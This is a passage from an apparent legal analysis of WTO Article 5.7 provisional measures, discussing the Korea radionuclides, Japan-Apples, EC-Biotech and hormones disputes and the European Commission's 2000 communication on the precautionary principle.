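The most detailed application of all four conditions, which no longer has legal force, concerned South Korea's restrictions on Japanese food after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in March 2011. That year, Korea required additional tests for radioactive substances in most Japanese food other than fish and livestock products. In 2012 it banned Alaska pollock from one prefecture and Pacific cod from five. In September 2013, after news of leaks at the plant, it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and extended the tests to other fish and to livestock products. The eight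 prefectures had supplied 5,000 of the 40,000 tonnes of seafood that Korea imported from Japan in 2012, according to SeafoodSource's *WTO Appellate Body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports*.

Japan challenged the measures, and the panel reported in February 2018. The WTO's *Korea – Import Bans, and Testing and Certification Requirements for Radionuclides* (2019), the report on the later appeal, summarises what the panel found on each condition:

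| Korean measures | Evidence insufficient? | Based on available information? | Sought more information? | Reviewed in reasonable time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 additional testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2012 bans on pollock and cod | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2013 ban on fishery products and additional testing | No | No | Yes | No |

In the first weeks after the accident, regulators did not know how much radioactive material had escaped or which substances it contained. Even Japan was taking emergency measures without a risk assessment. The panel considered that this had changed by 2012. Korea pointed out that much was still unknown, including how much material remained in the reactors and how contaminated the seabed was. The panel's experts replied that the best way to find out what people are eating is to test the food. A regulator could therefore assess the risk from a piece of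 cod without knowing what was still in the reactors.

Korea's early measures closely followed Japan's own, which was enough to show that Korea had based them on available information. For the 2013 measures, Korea gave the panel a list of documents, but the panel held that a list was not enough and looked for signs that Korea had used them. A government question-and-answer sheet from the time mentioned the Codex standard for radioactive substances in food, but the panel could not conclude that Korea had based the measures on that standard. In this respect a provisional measure may be harder to defend than an ordinary one, because under Article 5.1 a government can rely on an assessment that its legislators never consulted.

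Korea met the research condition by asking Japan for information and regularly checking public data. It failed the review condition because it announced a review of the 2013 measures in 2014 and then apparently abandoned it. The panel saw no evidence of work on the review after September 2014, and Korea gave no good reason for stopping. The finding did not depend on how many years a review of radioactive contamination should take.

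In April 2019 the Appellate Body declared all these findings "moot and of no legal effect". A panel may rule only on the complainant's claims and any defences that bear on them. Japan had complained that the measures discriminated against its products, restricted trade more than necessary and broke rules on publication and procedure. It had not claimed that Korea lacked sufficient evidence under Article 2.2 or had violated Article 5.7.

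Korea had cited Article 5.7 to support an argument about uncertainty, not to excuse its measures. It argued that because so little was known about contamination in Japan, the panel could not assume that Japanese food resembled food from elsewhere, or that Japan's proposed alternative would protect Koreans well enough. Korea also told the panel that the panel had no authority to decide whether the measures complied with Article 5.7. The Appellate Body agreed that the panel lacked this authority, and held that it should have considered only how the alleged lack of evidence affected the claims Japan had made.

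The Appellate Body also reversed the findings of discrimination and excessive restriction, so Korea could keep its measures, and it did (So 2020, *Korea*). The ruling on Article 5.7 makes procedural sense because a court should not decide a case that neither side has brought. But it lets a government use scientific uncertainty to resist other claims without showing that it has done anything to reduce that uncertainty. An exporter that wants a ruling on research and review has to ask for one at the start.

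### Exemption or right

The appeal also left open who has to prove what. In 1999 the Appellate Body called Article 5.7 a "qualified exemption" from the duty in Article 2.2 to have sufficient scientific evidence. In 2006 the panel in *EC-Biotech*, a dispute over European restrictions on genetically modified crops, described it as a free-standing right to take provisional measures. Lang explains that on the panel's reading, the ordinary rule and Article 5.7 apply to different situations, and neither is an exception to the other.

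The label matters because a party that relies on an exception normally has to prove that it qualifies. If Article 5.7 is such an exemption, the importing government must show that it meets all four conditions. If the article confers a right, the complaining country must show that the government failed to meet at least one.

Panels have not allocated the burden of proof strictly according to the label given to Article 5.7. In the codling moth case, the panel first asked whether the United States had raised a presumption that Japan had not met the conditions on research and review, and only then whether Japan had rebutted it. The Korea panel put the burden on Korea, which appealed the point. The Appellate Body set aside the panel's findings on Article 5.7 and so saw no need to decide who bore the burden. In the same report, it repeated the phrase "qualified exemption" without explaining its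 implications for the burden of proof.

Bohanes, in *United States – Certain Measures Affecting Imports of Poultry from China*, thinks people probably overstate the importance of the burden of proof in WTO disputes generally, while accepting that it has practical consequences. Those consequences are greatest when nobody has any evidence, as the codling moth case shows. The panel refused to extend its finding of insufficient evidence to apricots, pears, plums and quince because there were no studies of varieties of those fruits. The United States objected that this required it to prove a negative. Japan still lost on the four fruits on appeal, but under Article 5.1, because its risk assessment did not cover the question.

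Whichever label is right, there is a practical reason for the importing government to bear the burden of proof on research and review. It knows which studies it commissioned and when its officials last reviewed the results. A foreign government can usually only point out that it has seen no sign of studies or a review.

### Should a failure to do research void the measure?

Under the four-part test, a government that had good reason to act but neglected the research loses the protection of Article 5.7. Lang thinks this is a mistake. He would read the article's first sentence as giving governments a right to take provisional measures, and its second as imposing separate duties on governments that use that right. A government that failed to do the research would break WTO law and could face the usual sanctions, but its health measure would remain lawful.

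His case rests partly on the wording. The drafters put the duty to seek more information in a new sentence, and moved from what a member "may" do to what members "shall" do. They could instead have written that a member may adopt a provisional measure "provided that" it seeks more information. This is a fair point, but the word "provisionally" in the first sentence weakens it. If nobody has to review a measure to keep it lawful, it is hard to see what makes it provisional.

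Lang's main concern is the effect on health. If a government restricts a food additive on real evidence of danger and then misses its deadline for further research, the restriction becomes unlawful even though the additive is as dangerous as before. Some countries may lack the money or technical means for the research. Lang concedes that a government that loses a dispute will not always have to withdraw its measure, but he finds it unclear whether late research would remedy the breach, because the duty is to act within a reasonable period.

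He also sees a logical flaw. If Article 5.7 no longer applies, the measure falls under Article 5.1, which requires a risk assessment. But the government relied on Article 5.7 only because there was too little evidence to make one, so on his reading the law would require something impossible. This goes too far, because Article 5.1 forbids measures that lack an assessment but does not require a government to assess every risk. A government can always comply by dropping the measure. The result may be harsh, which is the health objection again, but it does not make the law contradictory.

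Lang also argues that the ruling gave Japan too little guidance. Because Japan failed the research and review conditions, the judges never decided whether the evidence on varieties was insufficient. Japan therefore could not know whether a proper study would make its testing rule lawful or whether the rule would fail anyway. Under Lang's approach, a panel would first have to decide whether the government was entitled to act at all.

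The United States had already raised the main objection in the codling moth case, arguing that without the limits in the second sentence of Article 5.7, governments could maintain provisional measures indefinitely and Article 2.2 would be "drained of content". Lang answers that a government would still need to show that the evidence is insufficient and that its measure rests on available information. If governments neglect their research, he proposes that the WTO supervise them more closely after a ruling.

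The first part of this answer is weak, because a government can keep the evidence insufficient by declining to collect it. Exporters can sometimes collect the missing evidence, but not if it concerns conditions inside the importing country. Closer supervision would help only if governments that ignored it faced consequences. The WTO's ultimate sanction is to let the winning country retaliate in proportion to the trade it lost because of the breach. If the ban itself were lawful and the only breach were a missing study, that country would struggle to show that it had lost any trade.

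The existing conditions also allow for most of the cases that worry Lang. A government has to seek information but does not have to find it, and it gets more time when the information is hard to obtain. A poor country facing an expensive research problem could rely on both points. The government most at risk of losing its measure is one that, like Japan, could have obtained the information cheaply but did not seek it.

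## When scientific evidence counts as insufficient

A government can use Article 5.7 only where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". The Appellate Body did not need to interpret this condition in the codling moth case, and it set aside the panel's findings on it in the Korean case. Judges have explained the condition more fully in disputes over apples, genetically modified crops and hormone-treated beef.

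### Insufficient for what?

Under Article 5.7, evidence is insufficient if it does not allow "the performance of an adequate assessment of risks" of the kind that Article 5.1 normally requires. The Appellate Body gave this definition in paragraph 179 of its 2003 report in *Japan-Apples*, a WTO dispute about a plant disease. It differs from everyday use, in which people usually call evidence insufficient when it fails to prove something, such as that a food colouring causes cancer. Assessors may express a risk in words, so a lack of figures does not by itself make the evidence insufficient.

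Uncertainty alone does not make scientific evidence insufficient. Assessors who conclude that a residue will cause between one and ten cancers per million consumers are unsure of the number, but they have still assessed the risk. Disagreement among scientists is not enough either. In paragraph 677 of its 2008 report on hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body noted that a government can base an ordinary measure on a respected minority view, so such disagreement need not prevent a risk assessment.

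Evidence that permits a proper risk assessment is sufficient even if the assessment finds no risk, and a government then has no basis for either an ordinary or a provisional measure. It also has no basis for one if nothing points to a risk in the first place. In the 2008 case, the EU argued that any measure without a supporting risk assessment must fall under Article 5.7, but the Appellate Body rejected this because the EU had ignored both situations.

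| What the evidence allows | What the government may do |
|---|---|
| An adequate assessment, which finds a risk that the government does not accept | Adopt an ordinary measure under Article 5.1 |
| An adequate assessment, although qualified scientists disagree about the result | Adopt an ordinary measure under Article 5.1, even on a minority view |
| An adequate assessment, which finds no ascertainable risk | Nothing |
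| No adequate assessment, but some indication of a risk | Adopt a provisional measure under Article 5.7 |
| No adequate assessment and no indication of a risk | Nothing |

### Fire blight and 200 years of evidence

Fire blight is a bacterial disease of apples, pears and other plants. In the WTO's account of the case, infected fruit oozes bacteria, which wind, rain, insects and birds carry to open flowers. To keep the disease out, Japan accepted American apples only from orchards where inspectors found no fire blight in three inspections a year. It also disqualified an orchard if inspectors found the disease within 500 metres of it, and required growers to treat the harvested fruit with chlorine. The United States challenged these rules in 2002.

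The main scientific question was whether a mature, symptomless apple could carry fire blight to Japanese trees. The panel found that researchers and growers had accumulated evidence on this for 200 years. The evidence was plentiful and of high quality, and it indicated that the risk was negligible. The panel's experts had growing confidence in it.

Japan argued that it had enough scientific evidence to justify its rules. In case the panel disagreed, it also argued that the evidence was insufficient and that Article 5.7 applied. According to Prévost, this was the first case in which WTO judges ruled on the condition that evidence be insufficient.

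Japan distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. "New uncertainty" arises when someone identifies a new risk about which little is known. "Unresolved uncertainty" remains when scientists have studied a risk at length without settling it. Japan put fire blight in the second group because it thought questions remained about bacteria inside mature apples and how they might reach a host plant. It complained that the panel had limited Article 5.7 to new uncertainty by describing the article as meant for situations with "little, or no, reliable evidence".

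In paragraph 184, the WTO's Appellate Body replied that insufficient evidence, not scientific uncertainty, triggers Article 5.7, and that "the two concepts are not interchangeable". But it thought Japan had misread the panel. The panel had referred to *reliable* evidence, so Article 5.7 can still apply when a great deal of research has not produced reliable results. Japan lost because it had not persuaded the panel that this was true of the research on apples. Many studies addressed even the specific questions Japan raised, and assessors could use them to evaluate how likely the disease was to enter and spread.

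The distinction between uncertainty and insufficient evidence is less sharp than the ruling suggests. If assessors are so uncertain that they cannot say whether a risk is negligible or serious, that uncertainty makes the evidence insufficient. The ruling is best understood as requiring a government to show how the uncertainty affects the assessment. Pointing to a question that scientists have left open is not enough.

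Japan's 1999 risk assessment was also inadequate. It did not separate apples from other plants that can carry fire blight, and it noted that the disease might enter but did not properly evaluate how probable that was. It also considered no safeguards beyond those already in force. The panel therefore found a breach of Article 5.1, and the Appellate Body upheld the finding. The poor assessment did not help Japan under Article 5.7, because the test there is whether the evidence would allow an adequate assessment, even if the government has not made one.

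### The moratorium on modified crops

In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged how the EU handled genetically modified crops. To sell such a crop in the EU, a company applied to one member state, whose authority assessed the crop. If other governments objected, the Commission consulted an EU scientific committee before the EU decided. In June 1999, five governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified products, and approvals stopped. No law imposed this moratorium, and the EU denied that the moratorium existed.

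The *EC-Biotech* panel, which reported in 2006, found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up. But it classified the moratorium as a decision about how to run the approval procedure, not as a health measure in its own right. The EU therefore did not have to base the moratorium on a risk assessment, and the panel did not have to consider whether there was enough evidence about the crops to make one.

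The SPS Agreement also requires governments to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay". The EU argued that it had acted prudently while the science and its own legislation were developing. The panel accepted that a government may take the time it reasonably needs to obtain and evaluate information, but it did not accept unsettled science as an excuse for not deciding. The EU could have rejected an application, approved a crop for a limited time or attached conditions. If there was too little evidence for a risk assessment, it could have adopted a provisional measure. The panel found undue delay in the general moratorium and in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

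A provisional ban under Article 5.7 commits a government to research and review, and exporters can challenge its reasons. A government could avoid these obligations by leaving an application undecided, but the panel treated such delay as a breach. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether the EU would have been wrong to refuse them.

### Why the national bans failed

Some EU countries had also banned crops that the EU had approved. EU law allowed such safeguard bans if a country had good reason to think a crop was dangerous. The dispute covered nine bans that Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed on types of maize and oilseed rape.

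EU scientific committees had assessed these crops before the EU approved them, and they kept to their conclusions after reviewing the six countries' reasons for the bans. The panel concluded from these assessments that there was enough evidence to assess the risks, so Article 5.7 did not apply. The bans then had to meet Article 5.1, and the same assessments counted against them because the committees had found no evidence that the crops would cause harm.

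Lang describes specific criticisms the governments had made of those assessments. Austria objected that nobody had examined one type of maize under realistic conditions or taken account of regional ecology. It also said that some risks were "incalculable in principle" in a predictive assessment. Greece pointed out that people there gather and eat wild plants related to oilseed rape. It argued that if the modified crop passed its resistance to weedkiller to those plants, the effects on people who ate them would be unpredictable, and that the original assessment had not considered this.

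The EU argued that the evidence was insufficient for the purposes of Greek legislators. The panel replied that the EU committee had considered Greece's information and found nothing that would change the original assessment. Lang thinks this reply answered the wrong question. The committee was deciding whether the new information undermined its conclusions, but the panel had to decide whether anyone could assess the risk to people who ate the wild plants. If the committee had never examined that risk, its finding would not show that there was enough evidence to assess it.

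Lang's objection is convincing in Greece's case, but it does not show that the ban was lawful. The panel only presumed from the existing assessment that the evidence was sufficient, and Lang acknowledges that better evidence or argument might have rebutted that presumption. Greece would also have needed some information suggesting that the resistance could spread to these plants and harm people who ate them.

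The panel suggested that a government could instead base a ban on a favourable assessment under Article 5.1 if it identifies uncertainties or limits in that assessment and explains why they justify the ban. It found that the six countries had not done this. Lang thinks the principle is sensible but was applied too strictly, because the countries had raised substantial and reasoned criticisms. His complaint is strongest for the countries that named a missing test or an unexamined exposure. Austria's claim that some risks are incalculable in principle would be harder to accept, because a government could say the same of almost any product.

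### Why the Cartagena Protocol did not help

The EU also argued that the panel should interpret WTO rules in the light of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty on trade in living modified organisms. The protocol allows an importing country to take precautionary decisions when there is too little relevant information for scientific certainty.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider relevant rules of international law that apply "between the parties". The panel took this to mean all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, here every WTO member. None of the three complaining countries had ratified the protocol, and the United States had not signed it, so the panel had no duty to take it into account. Like the Appellate Body in 1998, the panel also declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of international law.

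The panel's reading gives environmental treaties little influence, because the WTO has so many members that almost no such treaty will ever bind all of them. A judge could give these treaties more influence by asking only whether they bind the parties to the dispute. But that approach would not have helped the EU, because its three opponents were not bound by the protocol. The EU did not appeal, so the Appellate Body never reviewed the panel's reasoning on this point or on the safeguard bans.

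### Can evidence become insufficient?

After losing the first hormones case in 1998, the EU commissioned 17 studies of the six hormones. Its scientific committee reviewed these studies and other research in opinions published in 1999, 2000 and 2002. Relying on those opinions, the EU adopted Directive 2003/74/EC in 2003, which made the ban on oestradiol-17β permanent. The directive banned the other five hormones provisionally, because the committee thought it had too little data to estimate their risks.

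The EU said it now complied with the 1998 ruling and that the United States and Canada should lift their retaliatory tariffs. When they refused, it brought its own complaint, usually called *Continued Suspension*. The two countries answered that the evidence on the five hormones could hardly be insufficient. JECFA, the expert committee that advises Codex, had assessed all five, and Codex had adopted standards for all but MGA. The United States added that the EU itself had claimed in the first case to have enough evidence for a risk assessment.

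Everyone in the case agreed that sufficient evidence can later become insufficient. The United States said this could happen if scientists discovered a new way for a product to cause harm but knew too little about it. Canada gave the examples of new harmful effects, effects at lower doses and new sources of exposure.

The panel and the EU disagreed about how much had to change before scientific evidence counted as insufficient. The panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence that would "call into question the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge and evidence". It explained the phrase by analogy with nuclear physics, where the critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. The EU objected that quality matters more than quantity, and that a single good study can be enough.

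The WTO's Appellate Body reversed the panel's test in October 2008. It considered the test too inflexible because it required something close to a rare "paradigm shift" in the science. Small scientific advances do not make evidence insufficient, and neither does the possibility of further research. But under paragraph 703 of the Appellate Body's report, a government may act provisionally if qualified and respected scientists produce new evidence that casts doubt on the link between the existing data and the conclusions about risk.

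Under this test, scientific evidence counts as insufficient if a new study gives a good scientific reason to doubt that the data used in earlier assessments still allow an objective assessment. The study does not have to prove that a product is dangerous, or even that the earlier assessors were wrong.

### The study of children's hormone levels

The Appellate Body illustrated the difference with a 1994 study by Klein and colleagues, which the EU's committee had relied on. Older laboratory tests could not reliably measure very small amounts of oestradiol. Klein's team developed a test 100 times more sensitive, which found much less natural oestradiol in children before puberty than the older tests had.

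The body makes some of the hormones that farmers give to cattle, so if a child produces less oestradiol than scientists thought, a given residue in beef adds proportionally more to what the child already has. JECFA had relied on the older measurements. One of the panel's experts, Dr Sippell, called the new method a "quantum leap" and considered the existing data insufficient. Another, Dr De Brabander, said nobody could know whether JECFA's data were good until someone checked them with modern methods.

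Dr Boobis, another expert, said that nobody had adequately validated the new test. He accepted that boys probably had less oestradiol than scientists had thought, though not as little as Klein had reported. The panel concluded that the study did not overturn the fundamentals of existing knowledge. It also noted that the study concerned only oestradiol, which was not one of the five hormones under the provisional ban.

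The panel's second point is serious. The EU had to show a gap in the evidence on testosterone, progesterone and three other substances, and a measurement of oestradiol does not obviously create one. The EU's committee connected the two in its 1999 opinion, reasoning that scientists knew too little about how much hormone children produce and how quickly their bodies clear it for anyone to set a safe intake for any of the six hormones. The EU also argued that natural hormone levels are relevant to synthetic hormones with similar effects.

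The Appellate Body did not decide whether this reasoning was right. It held that the panel should have explored the connection and asked whether the study cast doubt on the existing assessment, rather than whether it transformed the science.

### How the level of protection affects the evidence

The panel had also ruled that a government's chosen level of protection has no bearing on whether the evidence is sufficient. It reasoned that disagreement about how much risk to accept does not change how large the risk is or how much scientists know about it. The *EC-Biotech* panel had taken the same view two years earlier.

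The EU said it would accept no avoidable risk from DNA-damaging substances deliberately added to food. It argued that evidence good enough for Codex might not be good enough for a government with that aim. The WTO's Appellate Body partly agreed. A government that wants more protection than an international standard provides may need to study questions that the international assessors did not examine, so its chosen level of protection can affect the scope and methods of the risk assessment.

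For example, suppose one country accepts a hormone residue as long as people eat less than a recognised safe amount. Its assessors need to know that amount and how much of the residue people eat. Another country accepts no added exposure to any substance that damages DNA, so its assessors need to know whether the hormone can damage DNA in living animals at the very low doses found in meat. The available studies might be sufficient for the first country's assessment but not the second's.

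A government that wants to keep out foreign beef could abuse the same reasoning by choosing a very high level of protection, then announcing that the existing studies do not meet its needs. The Appellate Body tried to prevent this by holding that the chosen level of protection does not decide the result, and that judging whether the evidence is sufficient must remain "a rigorous and objective process". This principle is sound, but it does not explain how judges should recognise a question that a government has invented to keep its market closed. The best check is probably the duty to do research, because a government that sincerely needs an answer should be able to say which study would provide it. The Appellate Body expects a government that adopts a provisional measure to identify the gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them.

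The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's use of JECFA's assessments as the benchmark for sufficient evidence. An exporter may cite them to argue that a risk assessment is possible, but the importing government may answer that the data are out of date or do not cover the risk that concerns it.

### What judges may ask scientists

Much of the 2008 ruling is about who should evaluate the science. The panel had consulted six experts individually. It generally summarised their answers on the permanent ban on oestradiol and followed either the majority view or the one it considered best argued.

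In paragraph 590, the WTO's Appellate Body said that a panel should ask whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support a government's risk assessment, but must not decide whether the assessment is correct. The panel must identify the science the government relied on and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. It must then consider whether the assessment's conclusions follow from that science and reasonably support the measure. Experts can help with each step, but the panel should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

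The difference could decide a case. The EU said no dose of oestradiol was known to be safe, while the United States and Canada said there was a safe dose and that residues in meat were below it. Dr Cogliano, one of the experts, told the panel that the evidence had established neither position and that the two were different assumptions for interpreting the same data. A panel that looks for the most convincing answer will choose between the assumptions, but under the Appellate Body's approach it should ask whether the EU's assumption has respectable scientific support.

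The Appellate Body developed this approach for ordinary measures under Article 5.1. It did not rule on the EU's complaint that the panel had also substituted its own scientific judgement under Article 5.7. But it said a government may adopt a provisional measure based on one qualified and respected view, if that view gives reason to doubt that the evidence allows an objective assessment.

This is consistent with the rule that controversy is not the same as insufficient evidence, because the two kinds of ban rest on different scientific views. The view that the data show a residue is harmful supports an ordinary ban under Article 5.1, while the view that the data cannot show whether it is harmful supports a provisional ban. The test is generous to governments, since they will often be able to find a scientist who holds the second view. But that scientist must explain why the existing data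 cannot settle the question, and a general wish for more research is not enough.

The Appellate Body also criticised the panel's choice of experts. Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis had taken part in JECFA's own assessments of the hormones, and between them had served as chairman, vice-chairman and joint rapporteur. The panel was asking them to judge an EU assessment that rejected JECFA's. The EU argued largely that JECFA's work was limited or out of date, and had repeatedly objected to experts with links to the committee. When the United States asked at a hearing whether the evidence allowed a risk assessment of the five hormones, Dr Boobis answered that JECFA had thought so.

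The panel had replied that scientists routinely review work that contradicts their own. Canada added that JECFA reaches its conclusions collectively, so no single member has a personal stake in them. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because people tend to identify with a conclusion they helped to reach. It held that consulting the two men had denied the EU a fair hearing, though it did not doubt their expertise or honesty. The ruling makes a panel's work harder, since few people know more about a substance than those who have already assessed it. A panel could still ask such people to explain the international assessment, but not to judge the government's.

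### No ruling on the hormones ban

The EU won most of these arguments but did not get a ruling that its ban was lawful. The Appellate Body can complete a panel's unfinished work only when the facts are established or undisputed. Because the panel had made too many errors and the parties disagreed about too many facts, the Appellate Body made no finding on either the permanent ban or the provisional one (paragraphs 620 and 735). It recommended new proceedings, but the parties later settled the trade dispute without a ruling on the science.

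The case therefore provides a test for insufficient evidence but doesn't show what would meet it. Nobody knows whether Klein's study and the other gaps the EU identified would have met it.

### When a new hazard overtakes a finished assessment

Suppose a scientific committee clears a genetically modified maize after testing whether it is toxic or causes allergies. Five years later, field trials suggest that insects feeding on the maize are failing to reproduce. Nobody had looked for this effect, and nobody knows how common it is or which species are affected. A government wants to suspend planting while scientists find out.

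In a 2008 article, written before the Appellate Body ruled in the hormones dispute, Lang argued that governments should be able to act provisionally when new evidence casts doubt on an earlier risk assessment, when someone identifies a new risk, or when critics expose flaws in the assessment itself. He worried that WTO law might not allow this. The *EC-Biotech* panel had treated a completed risk assessment as a sign that the evidence was sufficient, and the hormones panel had then required a critical mass of new evidence before it could count as insufficient.

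The maize is an example of a new risk. Lang argued that evidence can be sufficient for some of a product's risks and insufficient for others, so an assessment of allergies should not settle a question about insects. A sentence in *Japan-Apples* seems to contradict him, because the Appellate Body said that the question was not whether there was enough evidence on "a specific risk". Lang takes this to mean only that general evidence can help to assess a specific risk. His reading is the better one, because the Appellate Body went on to ask whether the evidence allowed an assessment of how likely fire blight was to enter and spread in Japan.

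The 2008 ruling largely removes the worry about new risks, because the Appellate Body said that Article 5.7 covers new scientific developments that cast doubt on an old assessment without providing enough information for a new one. The government in the example could therefore suspend planting if the field trials were respectable and the data did not yet allow an adequate assessment of the harm to insects. It would still have to do the research and review its decision, and it could not have acted on speculation alone.

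The French suspension of E171 is a closer case. The rat study appeared only a year after EFSA's 2016 assessment. One small study would almost certainly not have displaced that assessment under the critical mass test. France could reasonably have argued that the evidence had become insufficient under the Appellate Body's test. An exporter would answer that even ANSES had not thought the study undermined EFSA's assessment. France could reply that ANSES had also described the effects as new, and that no one yet knew at what dose they occurred or whether they occurred in people. France probably has the stronger argument, because EFSA's earlier conclusion could not settle a question that arose later.

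The ruling also meets Lang's concern about new evidence on a known risk. He had proposed that new evidence should be enough if it gave a regulator good reason to doubt that the earlier evidence was reliable or conclusive. The Appellate Body's test is very similar, but also requires the new evidence to come from a qualified and respected source.

The law is less clear when critics find flaws in an old assessment without producing new data. The Appellate Body refers to new evidence and new developments in its passages on changing science. But its general definition of insufficient evidence also covers a qualified scientific view that the existing data do not support the conclusions, and a published critique could contain such a view. Dr De Brabander's doubts about JECFA's measurements were partly of this kind. A government that can name the faulty method and explain how it affects the result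 therefore has a good case. Greece might have done better under this ruling, because it had named a risk that the assessment left out and because the Appellate Body accepted that a government's aims can affect which questions assessors need to answer.

A short gap remains between Articles 5.7 and 5.1 when new information is sufficient for a new risk assessment but assessors need several months to complete it. Article 5.7 does not cover this delay because it applies only when evidence is insufficient, and Article 5.1 requires an assessment that does not yet exist. Lang thinks this will rarely matter because WTO disputes last much longer than a few months. He also notes that the *EC-Biotech* panel seemed willing to accept a shorter review of an existing assessment instead of a full new one.

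The ruling is little help to a government that thinks science can never predict a certain kind of harm, as Austria did about modified maize. Lang asks whether such a government should be able to rely on Article 5.7. The Appellate Body describes insufficient evidence as a "transitory" state, which lasts until the government obtains the information it needs for a more objective assessment. That description can cover a question that researchers have failed to answer for decades, as *Japan-Apples* confirmed, but it is hard to apply to one that no research could ever answer. The government could not say what information it was seeking or what a review might change.

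## The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle

EU institutions use a broader idea of precaution than the one in Article 5.7. The main account of it is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a policy paper that lawyers usually cite as COM(2000) 1. It is general guidance and does not change the EU treaties or legislation.

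### Why the Commission wrote it

Food scares in the 1990s damaged Europeans' trust in regulators. The worst concerned bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a new fatal disease in people. The EU then banned exports of British beef. In 1999, Belgian farmers unknowingly gave their chickens feed containing dioxins, which are toxic industrial by-products. The European Commission's press release for the communication, *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), attributes a loss of public confidence to decisions taken, or not taken, without full scientific support.

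Governments had also begun to cite precaution when they kept goods out. European Voice (1999) lists EU bans on hormone-treated beef, Belgian chicken and baby toys containing phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. France used the principle to justify refusing British beef after the EU had allowed exports to resume. Without a definition, the principle could therefore divide the EU's own market as well as antagonise its trading partners.

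The EU's trading partners already suspected protectionism. The EU had lost the hormones case, which led to $117 million in sanctions, according to Reuters (Evans, 2000). The American Chamber of Commerce's EU committee, which represents US firms in Brussels, feared that defining the principle would lead to "the politicisation of science".

The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of more than 130 environmental groups, instead wanted governments to act early on a reasonable suspicion of harm and companies to prove their products safe. According to edie's *Europe accused of undemocratic revision of the precautionary principle*, the EEB also complained that the Commission was drafting the paper without officially consulting anyone outside the Commission.

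National ministers had asked the Commission for guidelines in April 1999, and Prodi promised them in his October speech. European Sources Online records that the health and consumer department led the drafting and nine other departments contributed, including those for trade, enterprise and the environment. The communication defends the EU's right to use precaution and is also meant to stop governments from abusing it.

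### When precaution applies

The European Commission sets two conditions for invoking the precautionary principle. A product, process or phenomenon must have an identified, potentially harmful effect, and scientists must have evaluated the risk but been unable to determine it with sufficient certainty because the data are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise.

The evaluation has four steps. Scientists identify what harm a substance can do, work out how the harm varies with the dose, estimate how much of the substance people encounter, and use these results to estimate the risk. The Commission wants scientists to attempt all four steps before officials act, but accepts that they cannot always finish. For example, a study might show that a chemical damages the liver without showing the dose at which the damage begins.

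Toxicologists often allow for uncertainty by taking a dose that does not harm rats and dividing it by 100, in case people are more sensitive than rats and some people are more sensitive than others. The Commission treats this as ordinary risk assessment. It reserves the precautionary principle for risk management, when the data are too poor for such adjustments or scientists suspect a cause but have not demonstrated it.

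This separation helps prevent officials from allowing for the same uncertainty twice. The Commission acknowledges that assessors who assume the worst at every step will exaggerate the risk. If politicians then add a further safety margin because the science is uncertain, they may restrict a product that is almost certainly harmless. The Commission therefore asks assessors to describe the assumptions they used to fill gaps in the data.

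Evans found that the Commission had weakened its text on minority scientific opinion. In an earlier draft, the Commission said that minority views could justify action, but in the final version it said only that officials should take "due account" of them if the scientists are credible and reputable. The draft was closer to the Appellate Body's hormones ruling, which lets governments act in good faith on a minority view from qualified sources.

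The Commission also had to explain why precaution applied to food, since the principle appeared only in the treaty's provisions on the environment. It relied partly on the treaty's requirement for a high level of health protection. It also cited a 1998 judgment on the British beef ban, in which the Court of Justice held that EU institutions need not wait until health risks "become fully apparent".

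### Who decides, and what they can do

The European Commission calls the decision on whether to accept a risk "eminently political" and wants officials to make it openly, involving everyone affected as early as possible. Officials may fund research, warn the public, issue a recommendation, set a provisional limit, ban the product, or decide to do nothing.

The Commission's version of the principle is about as mild as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, because it leaves officials free not to act. Harding (2000) quotes Axel Singhofen of Greenpeace, who said that requiring a risk assessment first was "diametrically opposed" to the meaning of precaution. This objection overstates the requirement, since the assessment need not be complete or conclusive. His worry about delay is more persuasive, because the Commission sets no time limit for the assessment, and environmental groups could point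 to years of slow assessments under EU chemicals law.

### The guidelines for a measure

Officials who do act must follow the same principles that apply to well-understood risks. The European Commission explains these principles in general terms, so the examples below are invented.

**Proportionality** means that a measure must suit the level of protection the EU has chosen. For example, if a contaminant in tuna might harm only unborn babies, and advice to pregnant women would protect them well enough, a ban on tuna would be excessive. The Commission also suggests tighter controls, reduced exposure or safer substitutes as alternatives to a ban, though it accepts that a ban is sometimes the only possible response. Measures must not aim for zero risk, but officials should not neglect harms that take 10 or 20 years to appear, because such harms can be prevented only at the time of exposure.

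**Non-discrimination.** Officials must treat comparable situations alike and different ones differently, unless they have objective grounds for doing otherwise. If a domestic and a foreign cheese contain the same amount of a suspect bacterium, officials cannot ban only the foreign one. If only one country's dairies heat their milk enough to kill the bacterium, officials may treat the two cheeses differently.

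**Consistency.** A precautionary measure should resemble those the EU has taken in equivalent areas where the data are complete. Suppose the EU allows a colouring that is known to give some people a rash, as long as the label warns them. If early evidence suggests that a second colouring causes the same rash, a similar label would be consistent but a ban would not. The guideline is harder to apply if the uncertain harm could be much worse than the known one, because the two areas are then not really equivalent.

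**Benefits and costs.** Officials must compare the likely consequences of acting and not acting, in both the short and the long term. For example, banning a water disinfectant that might cause a few cancers could let cholera spread. The comparison should include an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible. It should also cover how well each option would work and whether the public would accept it. Health carries more weight than economic considerations. The Commission refers only to the overall cost to the EU, so officials apparently need not count foreign exporters' losses.

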